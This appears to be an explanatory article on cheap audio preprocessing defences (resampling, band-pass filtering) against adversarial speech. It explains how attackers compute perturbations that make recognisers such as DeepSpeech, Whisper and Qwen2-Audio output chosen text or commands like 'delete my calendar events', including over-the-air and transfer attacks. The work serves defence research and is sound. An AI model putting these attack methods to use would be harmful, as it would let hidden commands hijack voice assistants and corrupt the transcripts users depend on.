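# Resampling, noise injection, pitch shifting and band-pass filtering as defences against adversarial speech

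## How altered audio misleads a speech recogniser, and why processing the audio can help

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text for uses such as voice assistants, automatic captions and dictation. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker with a copy of a recogniser can alter a recording so slightly that a listener hears the same words, but the recogniser transcribes it as a sentence the attacker chose. The small signal the attacker adds is the perturbation, and the altered recording is an adversarial waveform. Recordings that no attacker has altered are benign speech.

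Some defences retrain the recogniser, while others leave it unchanged and process the incoming audio. Four of these processing steps, or transforms, need so little computation that almost any system can run them. Resampling lowers the number of measurements per second and then restores it. Band-pass filtering removes very low and very high frequencies. Noise injection adds a little random sound, and pitch shifting moves every frequency up or down by the same ratio. These crude operations can sometimes undo a carefully computed attack because of how a recogniser processes sound and how an attacker searches for a perturbation.

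### From sound to text

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, and the number of samples per second is the sampling rate. Recognisers commonly work at 16,000 samples per second (16,000 Hz), so a three-second command is a list of 48,000 numbers. In the usual 16-bit format, each sample is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, though many programs rescale the range to between −1 and 1. An attacker who controls the file can change any of these numbers.

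The recogniser next cuts the list of samples into short overlapping frames. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, which uses frames of 25 milliseconds and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds. At 16,000 Hz, each frame holds 400 samples and shares 240 of them with the next. A Fourier transform then gives the strength of each frequency in a frame, and these strengths make up the frame's spectrum.

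A spectrum has more detail than a recogniser needs, so a bank of overlapping triangular filters adds up the energy in a modest number of frequency bands. The bands are narrow at the bottom of the range and wide at the top, roughly as the ear spaces them (the mel scale). *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) sets out these steps for Whisper, and they come down to one line:

$$S(m,\tau)=\log\sum_f |X(f,\tau)|\,M_m(f)$$

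Here $X(f,\tau)$ is the spectrum of frame $\tau$ at frequency $f$, $M_m$ is the filter for band $m$, and the logarithm compresses the wide range between soft and loud sounds. The result is the mel spectrogram, which shows the energy in each band over time. Whisper uses 80 bands and converts each second of speech from 16,000 samples into 100 columns of 80 numbers. This step also discards phase, the timing of each frequency's wave within the frame.

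A neural network then produces the text. Whisper works on 30-second chunks. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) describes how its encoder turns the spectrogram into features and its decoder writes out the text piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it. DeepSpeech, the older recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes 50 frames per second and gives, for each frame, a probability for each letter, the space and a blank symbol. The simplest way to read off the text is to take the most likely symbol in each frame, merge consecutive repeats and then delete the blanks, so that "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb".

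All these steps, from the samples to the letter probabilities, are differentiable, so one can calculate how a tiny increase in any sample would change the probability of any given text. Engineers use this differentiability to train the network, adjusting its parameters until the right text becomes likely. An attacker uses it to adjust the audio instead, keeping the parameters fixed.

### Computing a perturbation

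Write $x$ for the original recording, $d$ for the perturbation and $t$ for the text that the attacker wants. The adversarial waveform is $x+d$, and the attacker looks for the $d$ that solves

$$\min_d\ \|d\|^2 + c\cdot L(x+d,\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|d_i|\le\varepsilon$$

The loss $L$ falls as the recogniser becomes more likely to output $t$. The term $\|d\|^2$, the sum of the squared samples of the perturbation, keeps the addition quiet. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two, and $\varepsilon$ caps the size of any single change. Carlini and Wagner used essentially this form, but stated the cap in decibels relative to the recording. The program starts with a silent perturbation, calculates which direction to change each sample, changes them all, trims whatever exceeds the cap and repeats, up to 5,000 times. Once it finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the cap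 and continues until it can find nothing quieter, and this minimising is the attack's main weakness.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the recogniser to output a particular text. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the transcript to be wrong, and so increases the loss on the correct text. Untargeted attacks on speech are now of more interest than Carlini and Wagner thought. They considered them mostly uninteresting because making a recogniser write "sentense" for "sentence" does the attacker little good, which was a fair judgement of the untargeted attacks of 2018.

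Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. The calculation above needs the recogniser's parameters, so it is a white-box attack. In a transfer attack, someone without those parameters computes the perturbation on a different model, perhaps a public one, and hopes that it also works on the target.

### Measuring errors and loudness

The standard measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate (WER). To calculate it, one aligns the transcript with the correct text, counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and divides the total by the number of words in the correct text. If a speaker says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser writes "turn off a kitchen", the transcript has one substitution and one deletion for five spoken words, a WER of 40%. The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript may contain more wrong words than the speaker said. For example, transcribing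 "call home" as "open the front door now" gives a WER of 250%.

The character error rate (CER) is calculated in the same way, but with letters and spaces instead of words. Writing "the night" for "the light" gives a WER of 50%, because one of the two words is wrong, and a CER of 11%, because one of the nine characters is wrong.

WER counts harmless differences in spelling and punctuation as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text before scoring cut WER by up to half on some collections of recordings. Definitions of CER also vary. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) divides the character errors by the length of the longer of the two texts, so its CER never exceeds 100% and is not directly comparable with the usual CER.

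The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how loud the speech is relative to the perturbation. It is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the speech's average power to the perturbation's, expressed in decibels (dB). If the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1 on the −1 to 1 scale and the perturbation 0.01, the power ratio is 100 and the SNR is 20 dB. A higher SNR means the perturbation is quieter relative to the speech.

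Maximum amplitude, a cruder measure, is the largest change to any single sample. A cap of 0.01 on the −1 to 1 scale allows changes of up to about 328 steps on the 16-bit scale. Carlini and Wagner express the maximum in decibels relative to the recording's peak, so a perturbation that peaks at 100 in a recording that peaks at 10,000 is at −40 dB. On this scale, a more negative number means a quieter perturbation.

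A single click has a high maximum amplitude but hardly any average power, so the two measures can give very different results. However, capping the amplitude of the change guarantees a minimum SNR. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) requires at least 27 dB and so allows no sample to change by more than $\sqrt{P/10^{2.7}}$, where $P$ is the average power of the speech. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, the cap is about 0.0045, or 146 steps on the 16-bit scale.

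### Attacks since 2018

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and gave each one ten wrong target sentences. They made DeepSpeech output every target exactly, using perturbations with a mean level of −31 dB relative to the speech. This is roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking, and it puts the peak of the perturbation at about a thirty-fifth of the peak of the speech. Longer targets needed louder perturbations, by about 0.1 dB per extra character. The method also worked on classical music with no speech in it, at a mean of −20 dB. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing was easiest, and took less than −45 dB.

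Listeners could still hear these perturbations. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, hid theirs using masking, the effect by which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. For each short stretch of the recording, they calculated the level below which a listener would miss an added sound. They first found a small perturbation using the older method, then dropped the amplitude cap and penalised only the energy above the masking level, so the perturbation could be fairly strong wherever a louder sound masked it. All 1,000 attacks on Lingvo, a Google recogniser, succeeded. Volunteers who were played single clips and asked whether they heard any noise said yes for 19% of the untouched clips, 66% of those made by the 2018 method and 23% of the new ones. The difference between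 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. Maximum amplitude is therefore a poor guide to whether people will notice a perturbation.

Both attacks worked only on digital files. Sound that travels from a loudspeaker to a microphone picks up echoes and noise, and Carlini and Wagner reported that their perturbations did not survive the trip. Qin and colleagues tested both methods in simulated rooms and got a success rate of 0% for each. They then optimised the perturbation to work on average across many random rooms, and the success rate in unfamiliar simulated rooms rose to 63%. However, volunteers heard noise in all of these clips. After the researchers applied masking, volunteers still heard noise in 83% of the clips, and the success rate fell to 50%.

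Newer systems are still vulnerable. Audio language models are large language models that accept sound as input and can answer it or act on it. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used two to four seconds of noise, with no speech underneath, to make one such model, Qwen2-Audio, respond as if someone had said "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" or a similar command. They tested three target phrases, two durations and two caps on the perturbation (0.01 and 0.1), and every combination succeeded in all ten runs. They then played the noise from a laptop and recorded it on a phone. A perturbation optimised only for the digital file failed every time, while one optimised under random time shifts, added noise and missing frequency bands succeeded every time. This experiment tested the attack through the air in a real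 room, which the 2019 work had only simulated.

Keeping a recogniser's parameters secret protects it less than one might expect. Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on public recognisers and used them against versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The average word error rate (WER) rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

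Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, went further by not requiring the attacked recogniser to belong to the same family as the models used to compute the attack. They computed a perturbation that scrambles the internal features of several public speech models at once, and tested it on seven recognisers that were not used in the calculation, three of them commercial services. On English recordings, WERs rose from between 2% and 4% to between 20% and 64%, at an average SNR of about 16 dB. Random noise at a slightly lower SNR left all seven WERs below 7%. The WER of Qwen2-Audio, which they also tested, rose from 3% to 97%. The attacked transcripts lost most of their meaning, a much more serious failure than a misspelling such as "sentense".

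### Why a small change can break the attack

Every transform in this field is based on the contrast between random noise and an adversarial perturbation of similar loudness. The perturbation does its damage through its exact shape, so anything that spoils the shape should spoil the attack. Hussain and colleagues hypothesise that a recogniser's output for an adversarial waveform is often unstable, so that a small change to the audio changes the transcript a great deal, whereas its output for benign speech is usually stable.

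Processing the audio should disrupt a targeted attack more than it disrupts benign speech. Benign speech resembles the recogniser's training data, which for Whisper is 680,000 hours of audio from many rooms, microphones and speakers, and it still does with a little added hiss. The adversarial waveform is easier to disrupt because the attacker's program keeps shrinking the perturbation until it only just produces the target text. The attack also has to control the output across many frames at once. A three-second clip gives DeepSpeech 150 frames, and a wrong letter in any one of them can spoil an exact match.

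In early experiments, Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too faint to spoil the transcripts of normal recordings still removed the attacker's text. Qin and colleagues tested echo instead of noise, using simulated rooms. The echo raised the WER on benign speech from 4.5% to 15.4% and cut the share of sentences transcribed without error from 59% to 31%. The share of attacks that produced the attacker's exact text fell from 100% to zero. The transform hurts both kinds of recording, so the defence depends on its hurting the attack much more.

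The hypothesis describes perturbations that were not designed to survive processing, so it is less certain to hold for those that were. Carlini and Wagner made a perturbation withstand random noise by allowing the perturbation to be about 10 dB louder, and an attacker who anticipates a particular transform can make one that withstands it in a similar way.

Untargeted attacks are harder to defend against because they don't need to produce an exact sentence. If a transform spoils half of the perturbation, the other half may still cause many errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the full perturbation produced a WER of 193% against HuBERT, one of the models they had used in the calculation. Shifting it in time relative to the speech reduced the WER to 14%, as the hypothesis would predict, but halving the perturbation's amplitude still left a WER of 59%. Simple transforms also weakened the attack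 on VibeVoice-ASR, a recogniser outside the calculation, but the transcripts were still useless. The WER fell from 104% without any defence to 56% after resampling and 71% after either pitch shifting or band-pass filtering.

### What a defender may want

Whether a transform has worked depends on the defender's aim. The most ambitious aim is restoration, which means the recogniser transcribes what the speaker really said after the audio is transformed. Word error rate against the true words measures this. A more modest aim is to keep the attacker's chosen text out of the transcript, even if the transcript is still wrong. The measure is then how often the attacker's text still appears. Or the defender may only want to flag the recording as suspect, for instance because its transcript changes sharply when the audio is transformed. This method has to catch attacks without flagging ordinary speech.

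Studies that report only one of these figures are easy to misread. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, lowered the sampling rate of adversarial waveforms from 16,000 Hz to 8,000 Hz and then reconstructed the original rate. Against CommanderSong, an attack that hides spoken commands inside pop songs, this cut recognition of the attacker's command from 100% to 8%. As blocking, that is close to complete. Against the Carlini and Wagner attack they measured restoration instead, using DeepSpeech and two collections of recordings, and the same transform looks far weaker:

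| Recordings | WER without the transform | WER with the transform |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, benign | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| LibriSpeech, adversarial | 102.8% | 41.2% |
| Common Voice, benign | 27.5% | 31.2% |
| Common Voice, adversarial | 95.9% | 69.6% |

Four words in ten were still wrong on the easier collection and seven in ten on the harder one. A transform that raises the WER of untouched speech to 11.8% is unlikely to bring tampered speech below that, so its error rate on ordinary recordings sets a practical limit to restoration.

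CommanderSong and the Carlini and Wagner attack target different recognisers, so the comparison leaves some doubt. A single recording from Hussain and colleagues removes most of it. The speaker said "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", and the attacker had made DeepSpeech transcribe it as "browse to evil dot com". After filtering, the output was "srown to withe cot gom". This is not a working address, so the filter blocked the attack, but it recovered none of the speaker's nine words, and the WER against the true text is 100%. Resampling did better on the same file, with six of the nine words correct.

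A garbled transcript may be good enough for a voice assistant, because no harmful command runs and the user can repeat the request. In captioning or medical dictation it is a failure, because the attacker has still destroyed the record of what someone said. Garbling makes an alarm more likely to go off, since the alarm depends on the two transcripts being far apart. An untargeted attack has no chosen text to block, so the defender has to restore the original words or raise the alarm.

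## Resampling: lowering the sampling rate and restoring it

Resampling lowers the sampling rate of the incoming audio, for example from 16,000 Hz to 8,000 Hz, and then restores it to 16,000 Hz, the rate the recogniser is designed for. The restored recording has as many samples as the original but has lost the upper half of its frequency range, along with any part of the perturbation in that range.

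### The procedure

The sampling rate limits how high a frequency a digital recording can hold. A pure tone rises and falls once per cycle, and capturing both movements takes more than two samples per cycle. A recording can therefore hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate, a ceiling called the Nyquist limit. The limit is 8,000 Hz at 16,000 samples per second and 4,000 Hz at 8,000 samples per second.

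A tone above the limit does not disappear when the rate drops. It turns into a lower tone. Suppose a program measures a 5 kHz tone 8,000 times per second. Sample number $n$ falls at time $n/8000$, so its value is

$$\cos\left(2\pi\cdot 5000\cdot\frac{n}{8000}\right)=\cos\left(2\pi n-2\pi\cdot 3000\cdot\frac{n}{8000}\right)=\cos\left(2\pi\cdot 3000\cdot\frac{n}{8000}\right)$$

The term $2\pi n$ is a whole number of turns, so it does not change the cosine. The samples are identical to those of a 3 kHz tone, and no later processing can distinguish the two. This effect, called aliasing, folds the spectrum around the 4 kHz limit, so a 5 kHz tone appears at 3 kHz and a 7 kHz tone appears at 1 kHz.

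To prevent aliasing, the program has to remove the high frequencies before it discards any samples. For a three-second command, the round trip through 8,000 Hz goes as follows:

1. A low-pass filter (here called an anti-alias filter) removes everything above 4 kHz. The recording still has 48,000 samples.
2. The program keeps every second sample, which leaves 24,000.
3. The program calculates the missing samples from the ones it kept, which brings the total back to 48,000.

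The last step is interpolation, and it need not involve any guessing. If a signal contains nothing above the Nyquist limit, its samples determine the curve between them exactly. CCRMA's *Digital Audio Resampling Home Page*, from Stanford University's centre for computer music and acoustics, gives the general formula. For doubling the rate it becomes

$$\hat{x}[n]=\sum_k z[k]\,\mathrm{sinc}\!\left(\frac{n}{2}-k\right),\qquad \mathrm{sinc}(u)=\frac{\sin \pi u}{\pi u}$$

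where $z[k]$ are the samples that the program kept. When $n$ is even, the formula returns a kept sample unchanged. When $n$ is odd, the new sample lies halfway between two kept ones. The formula adds 0.64 times each of these neighbours, subtracts 0.21 times each of the next pair out, adds 0.13 times each of the pair after that, and continues outwards with smaller and smaller weights.

### Good filters and crude ones

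The weights go on for ever, so a real program has to cut them off, and the quality of the filter depends on how it does so. CCRMA compares two ways of stopping at the fifth zero crossing on each side. Stopping abruptly weakens the unwanted frequencies by only a little over 20 dB, which leaves up to about a tenth of their amplitude. Tapering the weights smoothly to zero over the same span weakens them by close to 80 dB, which leaves about a ten-thousandth. But the taper makes the edge of the filter less steep, so the cutoff has to be somewhat under 4 kHz to keep the whole slope below the limit, and the recording loses a little sound that the lower rate could have carried.

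Standard resampling software can leave reflected tones in the output at its default settings. PyTorch's *audio resampling tutorial* converts a tone of changing pitch from 48,000 Hz to 32,000 Hz with the library's default filter, and the result contains a visible reflected tone that was not in the original. The library's filter-width setting controls how much of the reflection remains.

Some programs skip the anti-alias filter and just keep every second sample. A component of the perturbation at 5 kHz then moves at full strength to 3 kHz, where it probably does not have the effect the attacker intended. But the speech folds in the same way. The hiss of an "s" lands among the frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another, and it is usually much louder than the perturbation.

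Crude interpolation causes a different distortion. The most common shortcut is linear interpolation, which here sets each new sample to the average of its two neighbours. DSPRelated's *Delay Line Signal Interpolation* points out that this is a simple filter and is most accurate at low frequencies. Its effect can be calculated exactly for the return from 8,000 to 16,000 Hz. A 1 kHz tone keeps 96% of its amplitude and gains a false tone at 7 kHz with 4% of the original amplitude. A 3 kHz tone keeps only 69% and gains a false tone at 5 kHz with 31%. Linear interpolation therefore adds false content above 4 kHz and weakens the speech just below it.

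Resampling with a poor filter or crude interpolation therefore alters a perturbation at frequencies that careful resampling preserves. This may make it a better defence against some attacks, but it also distorts ordinary speech more. Two programs that both resample to 8 kHz can give different results, so anyone who reports or repeats such a test needs to know the filter and interpolation method as well as the rate.

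### Nearly a low-pass filter

When the filter and the interpolation are both good, only the filter has a lasting effect. The filtered signal has nothing above 4 kHz, so discarding every second sample loses no information, and interpolation restores the discarded samples almost perfectly. Resampling cleanly to 8,000 Hz and back is therefore almost the same as applying a low-pass filter with a cutoff just under 4 kHz.

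Filtering is also additive. Filtering the adversarial waveform $x+d$ gives the filtered speech plus the filtered perturbation:

$$T(x+d)=T(x)+T(d)$$

The part of $d$ below the cutoff therefore reaches the recogniser with its strength and timing intact. Whether the attack still works depends on how much it relied on the part above the cutoff.

For the same reason, ordinary format conversion does not protect a recogniser from adversarial speech. Phones and video files often use 48,000 Hz, and a recogniser's software converts them to 16,000 Hz before doing anything else. This conversion removes only frequencies above 8 kHz, and a perturbation computed for a 16,000 Hz recogniser contains no frequencies that high. An attacker can convert the finished adversarial waveform to 48,000 Hz and send it, and the recogniser's software will convert it back to nearly the same samples, perhaps with a small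 loss right at the 8 kHz edge. To remove more, the defender has to resample the audio to below the recogniser's own rate and then back up to it.

In recent tests, the closest equivalent to cleanly lowering and restoring the sampling rate is a plain low-pass filter. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, put one in front of Whisper-small, a compact version of Whisper, and tested it on recordings from several untargeted attacks. The filter raised the word error rate (WER) on benign English speech from 4.75% to 6.45%. It reduced the WER from 61% to 16% for a standard attack that changes the samples in many small steps under an amplitude cap. Across five attacks that add a signal to the waveform, the WER after filtering ranged from 7.5% to 42%.

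The filter had little effect on their own attack, whose WER was 75% without it and 68% with it. The attack alters the features that a speech model extracts from the recording, rather than adding a signal to the waveform. A voice synthesiser then turns the altered features back into sound. The disturbance ends up at the frequencies where speech has its energy, so a low-pass filter cannot remove it without removing the speech. People who transcribed these recordings by ear got only 5.5% of the words wrong.

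### Results from earlier attacks

Yang and colleagues ran an early test of lowering the sampling rate to 8,000 Hz and then restoring it, using 50 recordings from each of two collections. The method recovered the speaker's words poorly, as measured by word error rate (WER).

Their character error rates (CERs) are more encouraging. On LibriSpeech, the round trip cut the CER of attacked recordings from 86.5% to 21.8%. It left about two words in five wrong but only about one character in five, so many of the wrong words must be nearly right. On Common Voice, the CER fell from 80.1% to 41.2%, which still leaves the transcripts hard to read.

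DeepSpeech normally uses a separate language model, which favours likely sequences of words, to correct its transcripts. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test without it, the round trip raised the WER on benign LibriSpeech recordings from 12.4% to 24.2%, compared with a rise from 3.05% to 11.8% with the language model on. The language model had therefore been correcting some of the errors that the round trip caused. It would help less in a recogniser for names, part numbers or drug doses, which are hard to predict.

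Another simple transform, replacing each sample with the median of its neighbourhood, did better than the round trip on LibriSpeech, with a WER of 3.6% on benign recordings and 35.1% on attacked ones. On Common Voice the round trip did slightly better on attacked recordings, at 69.6% against 73.6%, but its WER on benign recordings was still higher.

Downsampling worked much better when Yang and colleagues tested it on a classifier that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes", "stop" and "left". A word from a list of ten is far easier to recover than a sentence. An attack that evolved its perturbations by trial and error succeeded 84% of the time without a defence and 3.2% after downsampling.

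Resampling has also been tested on commercial services, mostly by people proposing an attack. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) presents an attack called *Occam*, whose adversarial waveforms stopped working after being resampled from 16,000 to 12,000 Hz and back. This is a mild treatment, since it removes only frequencies between 6 and 8 kHz. According to the paper, an attacker who knows the rates can compensate for the loss.

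Reducing the rate to 12,000 Hz stopped Occam completely, but when *ALIF* (2024) applied the same reduction to about ten of its own recordings, 38.64% of the attacks still succeeded. *ALIF* builds its perturbations from linguistic features, and it explains the result by saying that these mainly affect the frequencies of speech, usually below 8 kHz. That explanation is incomplete. The reduction removes everything above 6 kHz, so much of the perturbations' effect must come from frequencies below that.

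*Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) describes a harsher test on the recognition services of Baidu, Alibaba and iFlytek. The researchers found that lowering the sampling rate of 20 adversarial waveforms to 5,200, 5,600 or 6,000 Hz worked better than adding noise. These rates remove everything above 2.6 to 3 kHz, leaving less than an old telephone line carries. This probably does a lot of damage to benign speech too, and the comparison is fair only if the added noise does similar damage.

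### Changing the rate without restoring it

A program can also lower the rate without restoring it. If it then passes the samples to the recogniser as though they were still at 16,000 Hz, the sound speeds up. For example, a three-second command reduced to 12,800 samples per second, a factor of 0.8, has 38,400 samples, which the recogniser processes as 2.4 seconds of audio. The speech is 25% faster and every frequency is 25% higher. Smith (1992), in *Considerations in the resampling of digital audio signals*, describes resampling as the way to speed up or slow down a sound on digital players, which usually run at a fixed rate.

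Unlike the round trip, this procedure moves the whole perturbation, including its low frequencies, to other frequencies and times. Raising the rate also works, by slowing the sound down, whereas a round trip through a higher rate has no effect.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested sampling-rate changes on Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model, using noise that makes the model respond as if someone had said "Hey Qwen". They had optimised the noise to survive playback through the air, but not a change of rate. They tested both the original digital file and a phone recording of it. The third column below shows how fast the sound plays if the rate is not restored.

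| Rate factor | New rate | Speed if not restored | Success, digital file | Success, re-recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6,400 Hz | 2.5× | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 9,600 Hz | 1.67× | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 12,800 Hz | 1.25× | 100% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 16,000 Hz | 1× | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 19,200 Hz | 0.83× | 100% | 0% |
| 1.4 | 22,400 Hz | 0.71× | 0% | 0% |

Sadasivan and colleagues do not state whether they restored the rate, but they almost certainly did not. They describe a factor of 1 as the case in which the altered audio is at 16,000 Hz, which suggests that the other factors left it at a different rate. The last row is stronger evidence, because resampling to 22,400 Hz and back would return practically the same file, yet the attack failed every time. A change of speed easily explains this failure. Very poor interpolation conceivably could too, but then it would be odd that the attack survived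 a factor of 1.2.

If this reading is right, the table shows the effects of changing speed and pitch, and is not a sound basis for choosing a rate when the sampling rate is lowered and then restored. At 0.4 and 0.6, the sound also lost its higher frequencies, so the two effects cannot be separated.

Surprisingly, the digital file still worked when played a quarter faster or a sixth slower. The re-recorded noise failed after any change, probably because the loudspeaker, the room and the phone had already brought it close to failing. The re-recorded results matter more for a voice assistant, since an attacker in the same room has to send the noise through the air.

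These results all come from one target phrase. The ten runs behind each percentage used the same audio and differed only in the randomness of the model's text generation, which is probably why every figure is either 0% or 100%. A factor of 0.6 stopped both versions of the attack, but it would also make a user's speech 1.67 times as fast and much higher in pitch. The test includes no error rate for ordinary speech, so how well Qwen2-Audio would understand that user is unknown.

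### Choosing a rate

The main setting in the round trip is the lower sampling rate. Reducing it removes more of the perturbation but also more of the speech. The table shows how a few rates would affect the 80 mel bands that Whisper uses, calculated from the positions of the bands.

| Lower rate | Highest frequency left | Whisper bands centred above it |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 Hz | 6,000 Hz | 7 of 80 |
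| 10,000 Hz | 5,000 Hz | 12 of 80 |
| 8,000 Hz | 4,000 Hz | 18 of 80 |
| 6,000 Hz | 3,000 Hz | 25 of 80 |

Because the bands are wider at high frequencies, lowering the sampling rate to 8,000 Hz and restoring it removes half of the frequency range but empties fewer than a quarter of the bands. This preserves most of what a recogniser needs, but it also leaves most of the bands available for an attacker to alter.

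Testing can sensibly start with ordinary recordings from the people who will use the system, resampled through 12,000, 10,000, 8,000 and 6,000 Hz, with the WER measured at each rate. As the rate falls, the WER usually rises slowly and then jumps. To restore the speaker's words, the rate has to stay above the point where the WER jumps. A lower rate is tolerable if the aim is only to raise an alarm, because the user never has to rely on the transcript of the resampled copy. Hussain and colleagues settled on 6,000 Hz for that purpose. Attacked recordings are worth testing only after unsuitable rates have been ruled out.

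When the sampling rate is too low, the recogniser tends to confuse or drop consonants such as "s", "f" and "th". An "s" is a hiss with much of its energy above 4 kHz, and "f" and "th" are fainter hisses that are hard to tell apart without the high frequencies. People have the same problem on the telephone, which is why they say "s for sugar" when spelling a name. A transcript might have "fail" for "sail", or "light" for "lights". The rate needs to be higher if the WER rises mostly because of such mistakes. If vowels and whole words are wrong too, the cause is more likely to be a fault in the procedure.

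Two quick checks will find the common faults. The first is to pass a pure 5 kHz tone through the round trip at 8,000 Hz. Almost nothing should come out, and a clear 3 kHz tone means that the anti-alias filter is missing or too weak. The second is to count the samples. If a three-second command goes in with 48,000 samples and comes out with 24,000, its rate has not been restored, and the recogniser will process it as 1.5 seconds of fast, high-pitched speech.

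## Band-pass filtering: keeping only the frequencies that carry speech

Lowering and then restoring the sampling rate acts as a low-pass filter, and the chosen rate sets its cut-off. A band-pass filter lets the defender choose any upper limit directly and add a lower one, so the recogniser receives only the frequencies where most of the speech lies.

### Filters, cut-offs and steepness

A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below its cut-off and weakens those above it. A high-pass filter does the reverse. Using both in sequence makes a band-pass filter. For example, a high-pass filter at 300 Hz followed by a low-pass filter at 5,000 Hz keeps the frequencies between those two cut-offs. A shelf filter reduces everything beyond its cut-off by a fixed amount, so those frequencies become faint but remain in the signal. WaveGuard, a detector for adversarial audio built by Hussain and colleagues,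 uses shelf filters.

Real filters have a slope at the cut-off. For the Butterworth low-pass filter, a common design, the fraction of a tone's amplitude that survives is

$$|H(f)|=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(f/f_c)^{2n}}}$$

where $f_c$ is the cut-off and $n$ is the order, which sets the steepness. A tone exactly at the cut-off keeps 71% of its amplitude whatever the order. A tone at twice the cut-off keeps 45% with order 1, 3% with order 5 and 0.1% with order 10. (Digital versions usually fall faster than this close to the Nyquist limit.) "A low-pass filter at 4 kHz" is therefore an incomplete description, because a gentle one lets through a good deal of what lies above 4 kHz. Very steep filters have their own drawback. They ring briefly after a sharp sound, which can smear the burst of a "t" or a "k".

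### Where speech lies in the spectrum

The vocal folds vibrate at the pitch of the voice, which is around 100 to 120 Hz for many men, about 200 Hz for many women and higher for children. They produce harmonics, tones at every multiple of that frequency. A high-pass filter at 300 Hz removes the first two harmonics of a 120 Hz voice, at 120 and 240 Hz. The remaining harmonics are still 120 Hz apart, and listeners can tell the pitch from that spacing, as they do on the telephone.

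The mouth and throat strengthen some harmonics of the voice and weaken others. The resulting peaks, called formants, distinguish one vowel from another. Liu, Vunderink and colleagues (2024), in *How Private is Low-Frequency Speech Audio in the Wild?*, put the first two formants at about 500 and 1,500 Hz and note that the second contributes most to intelligibility. Both frequencies change with the vowel, and the second rises above 2,000 Hz for "ee". Consonants cover a wider range of frequencies, and the hiss of an "s" reaches well above 4,000 Hz.

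An ordinary recogniser fails when the formants are missing. Liu and colleagues ran Whisper on six clips of one woman reading in a quiet room. It made no errors at 20,000 samples per second, but the word error rate (WER) exceeded 97.5% at 800 samples per second and below, where nothing above 400 Hz remains. *CIS-BWE* (2025), which is about restoring missing high frequencies, reports DeepSpeech's WER on read sentences at sampling rates in between. The WER was 2.1% at 16,000 Hz, 6.1% at 8,000 Hz, which removes everything above 4 kHz, and 90% at 4,000 Hz, which removes everything above 2 kHz.

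Retraining shifts these limits a long way. In *Prosody-to-Text* (2026), a medium-sized Whisper model was retrained to transcribe speech using only frequencies below 450 Hz. On dialogue from a television series, it transcribed 5% of utterances perfectly and had a WER of 25% or less on 17%. This accuracy is far too low for practical use, but a listener would expect to make out almost no words in such a muffled recording.

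### Spare frequencies as room for the attacker

*DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) puts the range of the human voice at roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz, while recognisers usually train on everything up to 8,000 Hz. Band-pass filtering removes the frequencies outside the voice range, which an attacker could otherwise use to influence the recogniser without disturbing anything the listener needs. The quoted range is a little too narrow, since pitch lies below it and part of "s" above it, but the frequencies outside it do matter less to a listener.

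How much of a perturbation a band-pass filter removes depends on the perturbation's spectrum. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FIRM*, found that perturbations made under an amplitude cap spread almost evenly over all frequencies. If the spread is perfectly even, keeping only 300 to 5,000 Hz removes 41% of the perturbation's power, which makes it just 2.3 dB quieter. Keeping 300 to 3,000 Hz makes it 4.7 dB quieter. Perturbations hidden behind louder sounds follow the spectrum of the speech instead. They also have plenty of energy at high frequencies, but a filter that keeps the speech will also keep much of the perturbation.

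As with resampling, whatever lies inside the band passes untouched, so an attacker who expects a filter can simply put the entire perturbation there.

### Retraining a recogniser for a narrower band

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested both the cost of filtering and its effect on an attacker who knows about it. They used Kaldi, an open-source toolkit in which a neural network estimates which speech sound each frame contains and a separate search finds the likeliest words. Their filter works on the spectrum of each frame and sets every entry outside the band to zero:

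$$T(n,k)=0\quad\text{if } f_k<f_{\text{low}}\ \text{or}\ f_k>f_{\text{high}}$$

Here $n$ numbers the frames and $f_k$ is the frequency of entry $k$. Because the filter deletes entries outright, it has no slope.

For each pair of cut-offs, they trained three new models on 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal* and kept the one with the lowest WER on 333 test sentences. The WER was 5.90% without a filter and 5.55% with the best band, 200 to 7,000 Hz. The test sentences last 42 minutes, or about 5,600 words at an ordinary reading speed, so the difference is only about 20 words. Picking the best of many bands on the same test set would produce some improvement by luck alone, so it is safer to conclude only that a retrained recogniser can do without the lowest and highest frequencies and be no less accurate.

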